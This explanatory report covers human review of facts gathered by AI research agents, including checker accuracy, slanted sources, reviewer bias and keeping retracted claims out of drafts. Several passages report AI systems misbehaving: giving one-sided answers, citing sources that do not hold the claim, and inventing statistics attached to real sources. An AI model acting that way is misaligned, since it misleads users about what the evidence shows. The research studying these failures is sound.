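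Research reports are harder to check than chatbot answers. In 2026, Huang and colleagues tested several checkers on 621 sentences from such reports. Four older systems, which mostly compare claims with short search excerpts, judged 52.5 to 58.5 percent of the sentences correctly. The paper's figures imply that about 59 percent of the sentences were supported, so approving every sentence would have worked about as well. The team's checker, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them, reached 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5. It may have had an advantage, because experts had revised the answer key partly in response to arguments it had produced. Checking one sentence with GPT-4.1 cost about $1.16. Checking ten together cut this to $0.21 each, but accuracy fell to 76.3 percent.

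The weaker checkers also failed in different ways. The older systems often rejected sound claims because their searches found nothing. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team used as a checker, accepted 98.9 percent of the supported sentences, but a third of the sentences it accepted were unsupported.

Checkers do better when someone has already found the right passage. Liu, Zhou and colleagues gave eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a citing sentence and the relevant passage. With reasoning switched on, the models scored between 91.8 and 96.7 out of 100 at separating correct citations from incorrect ones. They were much worse at recognizing claims that were too broad or only partly supported, which are the kinds of error in B. These and claims that were too narrow made up only 11 percent of the test, so a model could miss many of them and still score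 high overall. The researchers also wrote most of the errors themselves, and real ones may be less obvious.

*RefVerifier* (2026) reports 71 percent agreement on verdicts for real manuscripts, where the software has to find the sources and passages itself. *GANDR* (2026), a system that checks legal answers, flagged 87.5 percent of the claims that two law-trained annotators thought needed attention, and 80.2 percent of its warnings were justified. The annotators saw only the claims the software had extracted, so this test could not reveal errors in claims the software had dropped.

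Agreement between two AI checkers is only limited evidence that a fact is correct. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 judged 160 items, and their agreement with each other was 0.83 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with human judges was only about 0.47, so they often made the same mistakes. Disagreement between models is a useful sign that a person should check the fact. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), people settled 378 cases in which six models had disagreed. Each model's verdict on factual support matched the human verdict in only 43 to 67 percent of those cases.

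### Quotation errors in human-written papers

People misrepresent sources too. Mogull reanalyzed 15 studies of research articles in medical journals and found that 14.5 percent of cited statements misrepresented the source (95% interval 10.5 to 18.6 percent). In 64.8 percent of these errors, the source contradicted the statement, was unrelated to it or didn't support it. The rest were smaller errors, such as writing "cancer" where the source covered only breast cancer.

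Earlier reviews put the rate at 20 to 25 percent. Many of the underlying studies divided the number of errors by the number of references, which inflates the rate because authors often cite the same reference more than once. Mogull divided by the number of citing statements instead. Ten of the studies did not report that number, so Mogull estimated it at 1.66 statements per reference, the average in four studies that did report it.

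Baethge and Jergas (2025) found a similar result in a larger analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, which combined 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and references. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong and that 8.0 percent of all quotations were seriously wrong, with no improvement since the 1980s. Zhan and colleagues found a higher error rate for research agents, 22 to 32 percent of claims, but they had chosen tasks to provoke errors.

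These errors matter for fact review because an agent can accurately copy a claim from a paper that misquoted an earlier one. For an important claim, the reviewer should go back to the original. For example, Samsonau correctly reports Mogull's figure of 14.5 percent and its interval in a discussion of how scientists use citations, but doesn't mention that the figure applies only to medical journals.

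## Recognising and correcting slanted material

A fact can match its source and still mislead. The town council's press release does report a 40 percent rise in bus ridership (fact A), and the newspaper columnist did call the free buses wasteful (fact C). But the user asked whether the buses cut car traffic, and a report that relied on either fact would push the reader toward an answer that the fact doesn't support.

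Slant takes four forms, and each needs its own correction:

| Kind of slant | Free-bus example | Where it shows | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded wording | "Ridership has soared" | In the record | Reword |
| Misleading framing of a true figure | "Up 40 percent", with no starting number | In the record, with the source open | Add context |
| Interested source | The council reports on its own scheme | In the record's source field | Attribute to the speaker |
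| One-sided selection | Eight facts from supporters, one from a critic | Only in the whole set | Search for the other side |

A reviewer can't detect one-sided selection from a single record, because each record may be fair and accurate. Reviewers usually strike a slanted record because nothing useful remains after they correct it. For example, if five newspapers repeat the same council press release, the reviewer can strike four of the records.

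### Correcting a single record

Readers miss most loaded words. In *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026) asked 214 Americans to click on the biased words in short statements about abortion, and compared their choices with those of three researchers. Participants without a training aid found 25 percent of the biased words. A group that had first read statements on a different topic with the biased words highlighted found 37 percent. Both groups were usually right about the words they marked.

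Participants also tended to rate emotional statements as biased, but emotion is a poor test of slant. "Two children died in the bus crash" is upsetting but neutral, whereas the word "admitted" hints at guilt in the calm sentence "the council admitted that costs rose".

Software can do some of the rewording. *AutoJourn* (2026) describes a pipeline for automated journalism that extracts several perspectives on a topic, writes a news text and then rephrases biased sentences while trying to keep the facts. This suits a record in which the slant comes from the agent or a careless source, but not C, where the loaded word is the opinion. If software changed "wasteful" to "costly", the record would misreport the columnist, because a scheme can be costly and still be worth the money.

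Fact A needs fuller attribution and more context. The record already names the council, but it should add that the scheme is the council's own. The reader also needs to know what the 40 percent refers to. Suppose the full press release says that ridership rose from 5,000 to 7,000 trips a day. People in the town made 10 million car trips a year before the scheme, or about 27,000 a day. Even if each of the 2,000 new bus trips had replaced a car trip, car traffic would have fallen by only about 7 percent:

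2,000 ÷ 27,400 ≈ 0.07

The starting year matters as well, since a 40 percent rise after a year of bus strikes would mean little. A corrected record might read:

*The town council, which introduced the scheme, reports that bus ridership rose from 5,000 to 7,000 trips a day after fares ended. It does not say how it counted passengers or how many of the new ones used to drive.*

Even in this form, A can mislead if the report presents it as an answer about cars. *An Interdisciplinary Approach for the Automated Detection and Visualization of Media Bias* (2021) mentions earlier work that distinguishes lexical bias, which comes from word choice, from informational bias, which comes from tangential or speculative material that sways the reader. Bus ridership is tangential to the question about car traffic, so the record should state that A does not measure car traffic.

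### When an opinion belongs in the report

Whether to strike C depends on what the user wants to know. The column contains no evidence about traffic, so the report can omit it if the user only asks whether traffic fell. But if the user asks whether the town should keep the scheme, the report has to describe the dispute, including the objection that the scheme is wasteful. Striking C as "biased" while keeping the council's press release would give the reader the impression that nobody objects.

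The record can keep the columnist's opinion without endorsing it, and should give the reason for the view as well as the columnist's name. If that reason is a factual claim, such as that most of the new passengers used to walk, it should get its own record and check. The report also shouldn't attribute one columnist's view to "many residents". A claim about how common the view is needs support from a survey, or at least the minutes of a public meeting.

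Reviewers should strike some opinions, such as "People are asking what the council is hiding." This accusation contains no claim that evidence could confirm or refute, and no reason that a reader could weigh.

### What the list leaves out

Even careful checking of the records can't reveal a fact that the agent never extracted. A study of the free buses may be missing because no search returned it, the agent didn't open it, the agent read it but wrote no record, or the aggregator dropped the record. In each case, the reviewer sees no sign of the study.

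Journalists who use AI tools already face this problem. For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Interviewees readily saw a risk to diversity when AI tailors news to readers, but when their own research tools left out sources, they mostly treated it as a technical fault that better prompts or models would fix. The paper distinguishes between the sources that exist, those a tool can retrieve, those it presents and those the journalist selects, and human approval covers only the last of these steps.

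An agent's search can also become one-sided without any intent behind it. An early document that supports one view leads to similar queries, these return similar documents, and the agent may stop before it reaches the other side. To measure this, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, give each document *i* a score *Y*ᵢ between −1 and 1, where the sign shows which side it supports. The direction of a pool of *N* documents is the average:

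*θ* = (*Y*₁ + *Y*₂ + … + *Y*ₙ) ÷ *N*, with *n* = *N*

If five studies score 1 and another five score −1, the average of all ten is 0. An agent that reads three that score 1 and one that scores −1 gets an average of (3 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5, and it can still cite all four correctly.

Xiao and colleagues ran a public research agent on 36 debate topics with the same documents in two orders, one with the supporting documents first and one with the opposing documents first. The order alone changed the average score of the first two documents the agent read by 0.58 on a scale spanning 2 points. By the fourth search, the agent was using different queries in 63.9 percent of the paired runs.

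The team's correction method first predicts the score of every document in the pool, including those the agent never opened. It then adjusts the result using the documents the agent did read, giving more weight to those the agent was unlikely to pick. On the debate topics, this reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23. The predictions alone reduced it to 0.24, so nearly all of the gain came from including the unread documents. On 200 questions from medical reviews, the full method reduced the error by only 9.2 percent, and the predictions alone did worse than a simple average of the studies the agent had read.

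The method needs a fixed pool, which the open web doesn't offer. Some documents may also be out of reach, for example behind a paywall. If they make up a share *ρ* of the pool and the reachable documents average *θ*₊, the average for the whole pool lies between

(1 − *ρ*)*θ*₊ − *ρ* and (1 − *ρ*)*θ*₊ + *ρ*

If the reachable evidence averages 0.3 and 30 percent of the pool is out of reach, the average for the whole pool could be anywhere from −0.09 to 0.51. The whole pool could therefore lean slightly against the side that the reachable evidence clearly favours.

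A pipeline can make omissions easier to find by showing the reviewer, as well as the finished list, the search queries, the results the agent didn't open, the pages from which it extracted nothing, and the records it merged or discarded, with a reason for each. The reviewer doesn't have to read all of this. They may be able to tell from the titles alone that the agent skipped every page critical of the scheme, and can then open a few of those pages.

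The rejected sources include only what the search found, so the agent should also search for evidence against its main findings. If it found that "free buses reduce car traffic", it could search for "free buses no effect on car use" and "free buses replaced walking". Singha Roy and colleagues' counter-evidence agent, by contrast, looked only in documents that the report already cited. If a new search finds no opposing evidence, the agent can note this in the report. Deleting supporting facts to make the two sides equal in number would discard good evidence.

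The user's wording matters too. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou et al., 2025) tested research agents on 168 debate questions, many of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" It counted an answer as one-sided unless the answer included statements both for and against the view in the question. In August 2025, the share of one-sided answers ranged from 54.7 percent for GPT-5 Deep Research to 94.8 percent for Microsoft's Copilot. Neutral questions would probably have produced lower rates, but the measure is lenient, since a single opposing statement is enough to pass.

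In one example, GPT-5 Deep Research gave one-sided answers to both the "pro" and the "con" version of the same question. A user can therefore ask the question both ways and compare the two lists of facts. Anything important that appears in only one list probably belongs in the other too.

### Models' preferences among sources

Language models also favor some publishers over others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models. In one experiment, a model had to choose one of three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The researchers repeated this for 3,855 events, sometimes hiding the outlets' names and sometimes swapping them between articles.

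The outlet names had a large effect. Most models preferred left-leaning and centrist outlets, and a story with a right-leaning perspective did better when it was attributed to one of those outlets. Instructing the models not to favor any source had little effect, and in some cases it made the preference stronger. The models were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, but the larger ones had stronger preferences, so it would be risky to assume that newer models don't have the problem.

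*An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) also found a lean to the left, but its evidence is weaker. The researchers asked three models to support or refute political statements with news from ten outlets. ChatGPT and Claude cited the left-leaning outlets most, while Gemini's answers rarely named any of the ten. However, the list had four left-leaning outlets and only three right-leaning ones. The models had no live search, and most of the headlines they cited matched no real article, so the study reveals little about agents that retrieve actual pages.

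A model's preference for certain sources can be sensible. In Khan and colleagues' tests, for example, models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers on health but only 19 percent of the time for papers on computer vision. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether such preferences are desirable in general. For fact review, the concern is that these preferences can determine which articles become records before the reviewer sees anything.

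Reviewers can check for slant by running the selection step twice, with and without publishers' names, and seeing which articles drop out. Specific instructions may also work better than general ones. When Khan and colleagues told a model that was choosing between Amazon sellers to focus on price, it picked the cheapest offer 70 percent of the time, up from 48.4 percent. By analogy, "find two sources that dispute the council's figure" may work better than "be unbiased" because it gives the agent a definite task, though the paper did not test such an instruction for news.

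### How far people agree on what is slanted

Two reviewers who compare a number with its source will usually reach the same verdict, but they often disagree about whether material is slanted. Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, had 354 Americans rate news articles for four types of bias. Among people who rated the same article with the same definition, agreement (alpha) was 0.39 overall. It was 0.56 for political bias, but only 0.18 for missing or misleading context, 0.17 for biased language and 0.11 for gender bias. Confidence did not help identify reliable raters, because confident people gave more extreme ratings without agreeing more with each other.

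Ratings also depended on how biased language was defined. The average was 3.77 out of 6 when the definition described it as slanted word choice, but 2.97 for the same articles when the definition described it as demeaning labels. Longer explanations of the same idea made little difference. Changing the definition affected four language models' ratings even more than people's in nearly every comparison. As with AI checks of citations, ratings from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed closely with each other but only moderately with those from human raters.

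Expertise improves agreement somewhat. Trained experts who labelled sentences for *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE* (2022) reached an alpha of about 0.4, compared with 0.21 for the earlier dataset *MBIC* (2021). In MBIC, people with similar politics agreed more often, which suggests that their labels partly reflected their own views. The three researchers in Hinterreiter and colleagues' study reached 0.47 on single words. All three marked "Team Blue made a risky bet" in a text about the Democrats and abortion, but only two marked "curdling" in the phrase "a curdling economy".

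A high overall score can hide this kind of disagreement. For *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023), a linguist who specialized in media bias and a computer scientist sorted 6,191 sentences into factual statements, biased statements and quotations. Their overall agreement was 0.82 on a similar scale. But the specialist marked 546 sentences as biased and the computer scientist 294, with only 261 in common. Of the sentences that at least one of them considered biased, they agreed on fewer than half:

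261 ÷ (546 + 294 − 261) ≈ 0.45

The score was high because most sentences were plainly factual or plainly quotations.

A verdict of "slanted" is a weak reason on its own to strike a record. If the reviewer also has to name the kind of slant, point to the words or the missing context, and propose a correction, a colleague can check the verdict. A team can also agree on one definition of slant before it starts, which makes verdicts more consistent but does not prove that the definition is right.

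### The reviewer's own bias

Reviewers have opinions too, and the classic study of how opinions affect the reading of evidence is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford students and selected 24 who firmly supported the death penalty and 24 who firmly opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other finding that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so neither result always had the better method.

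For each study, the students first saw the result and then the method, the criticisms and the replies to them. They rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, on scales from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
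| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Both groups gave higher ratings to the study that agreed with them. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. The students also said the mixed evidence had moved them further toward their original side, by 1.5 points for supporters and 1.7 for opponents. The researchers took this as evidence of polarization.

The finding about ratings has replicated better than the finding about polarization. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and found the same pattern in the ratings, with gaps of similar size. They object to the polarization finding because all of the original students saw the same mixed evidence and there was no control group. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, people on both sides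 moved in the direction of the evidence. They also point out that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much they had changed. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had earlier concluded that genuine polarization from mixed evidence occurs but is infrequent.

For fact review, the ratings are the more worrying result. A reviewer who judges unwelcome evidence more harshly can distort a report without becoming more extreme, because the reviewer's judgement decides what the drafting model gets. Edwards and Smith (1996) discuss a possible mechanism, in which people accept arguments at face value when they fit prior beliefs and scrutinize them when they don't. Such a reviewer may find real flaws in every record on one side and never look for the same flaws on the other.

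Suppose a list has 10 accurate facts on each side of a question. The reviewer strikes 10 percent of the welcome facts and 40 percent of the unwelcome ones:

10 × (1 − 0.10) = 9

10 × (1 − 0.40) = 6

The drafting model now works from 9 facts on one side and 6 on the other. All 15 are accurate, so checking the report's citations would not reveal the problem. The overall false-strike rate of 5 out of 20, or 25 percent, looks like general strictness, and the slant shows only when the rate is calculated separately for each side.

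The effect also builds on any slant already in the list. Review multiplies the ratio of welcome to unwelcome facts by 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5. If the agent had found 10 welcome facts and 5 unwelcome ones, review would raise the ratio from 2:1 to 3:1.

Intending to be fair does little to prevent bias. Ditto and colleagues (2018) write in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* that people are generally unaware when political loyalties have affected their judgement. In Hinterreiter and colleagues' experiment, both liberals and conservatives were worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when a statement matched their own politics. Highlighting improved detection overall but did not remove this effect.

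Hearing arguments for both sides may help reviewers judge slanted material. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged disputed factual claims after AI systems had either debated them or argued for only one side. With debate, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and debate did better than one-sided advice both for people with mainstream beliefs and for skeptics. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that when judges received one-sided advice, their confidence rose from 57 to 73 percent while their accuracy fell. An AI assistant that only explains why a record looks slanted could therefore make a reviewer more confident in a wrong judgment. Having it also argue for keeping the record would be safer.

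Before striking a record, a reviewer can ask whether the same flaw would have been enough to strike a fact supporting the other side. A second reviewer with different views can apply the same test to the struck records. Unequal strike rates show where a second look is worthwhile, but they don't prove bias, since one side may have worse evidence.

### Weight of evidence or range of opinion

Even a fair reviewer needs some idea of what a balanced set of facts looks like. One view is that each position should get space in proportion to the evidence for it. If twenty good studies find an effect and one weak study doesn't, equal space would make a settled question look open. The other view is that a report should show the range of positions people hold, because readers can't judge a dispute if the reviewer has already removed one side.

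Researchers have built both ideas into measures for grading AI reports. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues mark an answer as one-sided whenever either side is missing, however strong the evidence is. Dong and colleagues compare a report with their expert-checked graph of the evidence to see whether the report's certainty and spread of evidence match how disputed the topic is in the graph. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026), a survey of work on perspectives in text, questions the common assumption that more diversity is always better and describes a tension between pluralism and epistemic responsibility, the duty to take care over what is true.

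Supporters of proportional balance can point out that the number of documents supporting a view is a bad guide to whether it is true. For example, six of nine articles about the free buses might praise the scheme but all repeat the council's press release, while the other three criticise it based on their own separate research. Scoring praise as 1 and criticism as −1 gives an average of (6 − 3) ÷ 9, or about 0.33. Counting the press release only once gives (1 − 3) ÷ 4, or −0.5. Xiao and colleagues' measure treats all documents equally by default, but it allows weights for quality or repeated sources if someone sets them in advance.

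The best argument for including a range of opinion is that somebody has to decide how much weight each piece of evidence gets, and that person can get it wrong. The death penalty experiment shows how easily people find faults in studies they dislike. The published evidence may also be lopsided because one side had more money for research. If a report includes a minority view and the reasons for it, readers can notice when the evidence has been weighted badly. But a report can't include every view, and choosing which ones to include also takes judgement.

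Much of the disagreement goes away once the reviewer separates questions of fact from questions of value. Whether car traffic fell is a question of fact, so the university study should count for far more than a columnist's impression. Whether the scheme is wasteful also depends on what people think €2 million a year should buy. The cost of €6.67 per avoided car trip (fact D) is relevant but can't settle the matter, because it leaves out what free travel is worth to passengers who never owned a car. On that question the report should present the main positions and their reasons, and still correct any false claim that one side relies on.

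## What happens between approval and the finished report

Suppose the university withdraws its traffic study because several road sensors had failed. The study was the only source for Fact B, the estimated 3 percent fall in car trips, so the reviewer strikes it. Striking the fact is quick, but the claim may already appear elsewhere. Fact D, the cost of €6.67 per avoided car trip, is calculated from the 3 percent estimate. The aggregator's notes may say that driving declined slightly. If the agent can still search, it may find a news article about the study that doesn't mention the withdrawal. The result may also be in the drafting model's training data.

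The software therefore has to keep B out of the report, find everything derived from it, and stop the drafting model from restoring it from other notes or from training. It should keep the struck record so that it can recognize the same claim if the agent extracts it again. It should also keep the reason for the strike, which helps determine what else to remove. All records from a withdrawn study should be struck, but the ridership claim still stands when a reviewer strikes a duplicate of the council's press release.

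Striking B doesn't establish the opposite either. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, distinguish withdrawing a statement from asserting its negation. Without B, the report can't say whether car trips fell or stayed the same. It should say that the agent found no usable measurement.

### Finding what depends on a struck fact

The classic method for tracking such dependencies is the truth maintenance system. Jon Doyle described it in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977), though later work usually cites Doyle's 1979 paper on it. The system stores a justification for each belief, which consists of the other beliefs it follows from. When someone withdraws an assumption, the system uses these justifications to update only the affected beliefs.

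Applied to fact records, the rule is that a record *r* stays "in" if nobody has struck it and at least one of its justifications holds. A justification *J* holds if all of its members are in:

in(*r*) = not struck(*r*), and for some *J* of *r*: in(*x*) for every *x* in *J*

Each chain of justifications must end in a source. Otherwise, two notes that cite each other could each justify keeping the other after their only source is gone.

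D has a single justification, {B, yearly cost, yearly car trips}, so it goes out when the reviewer strikes B. Anything built on D also goes out, such as a note that free buses avoid car trips more cheaply than a new tram line would. If toll cameras had independently recorded a 3 percent fall and the agent had stored this as fact E, D would have a second justification, {E, yearly cost, yearly car trips}, and could stay in with a new citation. If the reviewer corrects B instead of striking it, the software has to recalculate D.

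Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a less deceptive name for the method. The system tracks whether a belief still has reasons behind it, not whether the belief is true, so D could stay in even if the council had misreported the cost.

The method works well for calculations like D, because the software records which numbers went in. It is harder to apply to a note written by a language model, because the model leaves no reliable trace of what it relied on. Several systems from 2026 apply truth maintenance to the memory of AI agents, but they still have trouble identifying what each note depends on. *PACMI* (2026) relies on annotations for these links. In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a model extracts the links but has access to only part of the stored memory. *TRACE* (2026) uses models to search for unstated dependencies, with no guarantee of finding them all.

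Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, measured what goes wrong when software ignores these links. A language model built a network of facts, inferred links, and summaries from the abstracts of 300 cancer papers, 61 of which had been retracted. Deleting only the facts extracted from the retracted papers helped only slightly, reducing the share of test searches that returned something the remaining papers didn't support from 32.2 percent to 28.0 percent. Most of the unsupported material was in the inferred links and summaries.

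Choudhary's remedy is to have the model write a "receipt" for each item when it creates the item. The receipt lists alternative sets of evidence, each of which the model claims would be enough on its own. If *X* is the deleted evidence, an item survives when at least one of its sets *S*ᵢ contains none of it:

*S*ᵢ ∩ *X* = ∅ for some *i*

To test the receipts, Choudhary showed the model only the remaining evidence and asked it five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. About two thirds of the receipts for summaries were wrong, nearly always because they kept a summary that should have been removed. A summary makes several claims, and evidence for one sentence was enough to keep the whole summary. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts agreed with the test 100 percent of the time in one deletion experiment and 88 percent in another. A pipeline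 that stores notes should therefore link each sentence to its records, so that a strike removes only the affected sentence.

A reviewer who reruns the whole pipeline without the withdrawn source can expect a new list of facts, many of which nobody has checked. When Choudhary built the network twice from the same 300 abstracts, the two versions differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248.

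### Three ways to keep a struck claim out

Once the software has identified what to remove, it has to make sure the drafting model leaves it out. There are three main safeguards, which a pipeline can combine.

| Safeguard | What happens to B | How B can still return |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to omit it | B stays in the model's input, with an instruction to ignore it | The model uses it anyway |
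| Supply only approved records | B never reaches the drafting model | Through leftover notes, surrounding text or training |
| Check each drafted sentence | The software flags any sentence that no approved record supports | The checker makes a mistake |

Telling the model to omit a claim is the easiest option and the least reliable. Park and colleagues tested ten models on tasks in which they withdrew a piece of evidence that was still visible in the conversation. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. When withdrawing a candidate's priority changed the right answer, the models got it right 93.1 percent of the time. When that candidate also had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they got it right only 46.7 percent of the time. Many models apparently rejected the candidate because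 one reason for the choice was gone, even though the other still held.

The models also made the opposite mistake. In a task about tracking changes over time, they were right in only 56.4 percent of the cases where the answer should have changed, compared with 76.1 percent before the withdrawal. Brief reasoning before the answer raised the 46.7 percent in the first task to 74.5 percent. An instruction to review the remaining evidence helped much less, improving accuracy by an average of 3.2 points across five of the models in cases where the answer should have stayed the same. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so today's leading models may do better. Still, a drafting model given B with an "ignore this" note could repeat B anyway, or could drop sound facts about traffic along with it.

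The second safeguard avoids this problem by never showing B to the drafting model. It builds on older research that separated choosing content from writing it. In *Select and Attend* (Shen, Suzuki and colleagues, 2019), one part of a model selects words from a source and another part turns them into a sentence, so a person can change the text by changing the selection. For a news item about Sri Lanka, selecting "closure" and "schools" produced a headline about school closures, and adding "military campaign" produced one that also mentioned fears of war.

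Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, applied the idea to text with citations. Their method has three steps:

1. The model selects relevant passages from the sources.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each planned sentence.
3. It writes one sentence at a time, using the next group *C* and the sentences *s* already written.

The third step looks for the most probable next sentence under these conditions:

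*p*(*s*ᵢ₊₁ | *s*₁, …, *s*ᵢ, *C*ᵢ₊₁)

Each group of passages then serves as the citation for its sentence. A person reviewing facts could remove passages between the first and second steps, though the study didn't test this.

Human judges evaluated a version that combined the last two steps. In question answering, they found that the cited passages fully supported 94.4 percent of its sentences, compared with 87.6 percent for a method that cited whole documents. In summaries of several documents, the new method did worse, at 79.9 percent against 89.3 percent. But its shorter citations cut checking time from 59 seconds to 35 for the answers and from 47 to 22 for the summaries.

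Some unapproved details got into the report because the model, while writing, still saw the selected passages marked inside their original documents. About 42 percent of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the details that the selected passage didn't support often came from the same sentence as the passage or the one next to it. If a reviewer approves a passage about bus ridership but strikes the sentence beside it about car traffic, the traffic claim could still enter the draft. Giving the model only the approved passage would prevent this, though the model might then misread it for lack of context.

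A removed claim can also get back into the report through leftover notes. Ouilhet Olmos (2026), in *The Interface Is Downstream*, describes a personal AI agent that cited a book note for a claim about courage and fear. The agent had never opened the note for that answer, and the note didn't contain the claim. The claim came from a summary the agent had written earlier, which the answer didn't mention. A reviewer examined 33 citations from this agent and judged that a hidden text like this had supplied the claim in 16 cases and part of it in 4. This is one person's system and one reviewer's judgment, but the same could happen to B. The draft could take it from an old summary and cite an approved source for it.

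Neither of the first two safeguards removes what the drafting model learned in training, so the software has to compare the finished sentences with the approved records.

*REPORT-OPS* (Konate, Akewar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a check of this kind. It writes reports for staff at a supercomputing centre, who might ask why use of a machine fell in a particular month. Rules written in advance state what evidence each kind of claim needs. For example, an outage can explain the fall only if it affected the right machine during the right period. The software marks each required piece of evidence as present, missing, invalid, conflicting or unavailable. It then allows the claim, adds a limitation or blocks it. In one test, a user asked which person was behind a faulty program. The records identified the program but not the person, so the correct response was to give no name.

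The researchers tested the system on 68 questions with three language models. They used two measures:

- **Pass rate:** the share of reports that scored at least 80 out of 100, averaged over two AI judges.
- **Claim-support precision:** the share of a report's factual and explanatory claims that had valid evidence or that the report presented as permitted, qualified inferences.

Adding the evidence gate raised claim-support precision from 40.58 to 90.06 percent. The pass rate was 70.42 percent without the gate and 68.63 percent with it, not a significant difference. The judges compared each report with a list of required and prohibited claims but did not see the evidence the system had retrieved. Unsupported extra claims may therefore have barely lowered a report's score, so a high overall score is weak evidence that a claim struck during review is absent from the report.

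The gate was much better at filtering single claims than at deciding when to qualify or withhold an answer. In cases that called for a qualified answer or none, the full system still gave an unqualified answer 76.92 percent of the time, compared with 82.05 percent without the gate. All the questions came from one facility, and the researchers wrote both the rules and the reference answers. No person reviews the routine reports, so the gate checks claims only against evidence. A pipeline with fact review would also have to require a reviewer's approval.

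### Which agent introduces the errors

A check of the final text can show that a sentence is wrong without showing where the error arose. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing errors to the agent that introduced them. The method compares each agent's output only with the input that agent received, so an agent isn't blamed for faithfully repeating a mistake in its input.

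For each sentence, a language model first looks for supporting passages in the agent's input. If the support is incomplete, the sentence counts as a hallucination. If the support is complete, the model discards the passages that carry no citation and checks whether the rest are enough. Finally, it checks whether the sentence carries over the citations it needs. This gives four types of error:

| Error | What went wrong | Example |
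|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The input doesn't fully support the sentence | Details about Japanese consumers that were in none of the agent's notes |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence relies on a note without a citation | A point about trading software from an uncited note |
| Uncited output | The agent dropped the citation | A claim from a 1992 letter to Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders, without the link |
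| Insufficient citations | The citation covers only part of the sentence | A press release that gives an investment of $1 billion, but not its share of annual income |

The first example suggests how a fact the reviewer struck could still appear in the report if the model learned it in training. The page cited for the Japanese study included some of the added details, but the agent's notes didn't. Hirsch and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was already familiar with the subject.

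The team tested three open-source research systems (AI-Q from Nvidia, MS-Agent from ModelScope, and TrajectoryKit) on 20 research questions. They sampled up to 10 sentences per system for each question. The table shows the percentage of outputs with an error.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search step: snippets copied from one document | 3.8 | 6.4 | Not tested |
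| Search step: summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Planner's outline | 22.0 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reporter's chapters | No such agent | 61.6 | No such agent |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

AI-Q's search summaries combine several documents, while the other two systems summarize one document at a time. This probably explains much of the gap between 62.0 percent and the two lower figures, though the systems also used different models. The 3.8 percent for AI-Q's snippets comes from an easier test, because a copied snippet can fail only by losing its context. Even so, the results support using fact records that stay close to a single passage rather than notes that combine several sources.

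The team also traced errors in the final reports to their origin. They started with a faulty sentence and tested whether the agent that wrote it had been faithful to its input. If it had, they tested the agent that had supplied the input, and so on until they found the error or reached a source document.

In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7 percent of the final-report errors, although the researcher's notes and the search summaries had much higher error rates. The orchestrator writes the final text, and much of what the other agents produce never reaches it. About 31 percent of the final-report errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. The split was nearly the same among the errors the orchestrator introduced. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator introduced 52.6 percent of the errors and the reporter 47.4 percent. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator introduced all of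 them, and 95 percent were hallucinations, often an invented statistic attached to a real source. TrajectoryKit ran on a small model throughout, which may explain the difference, but the study didn't test the same system with different models.

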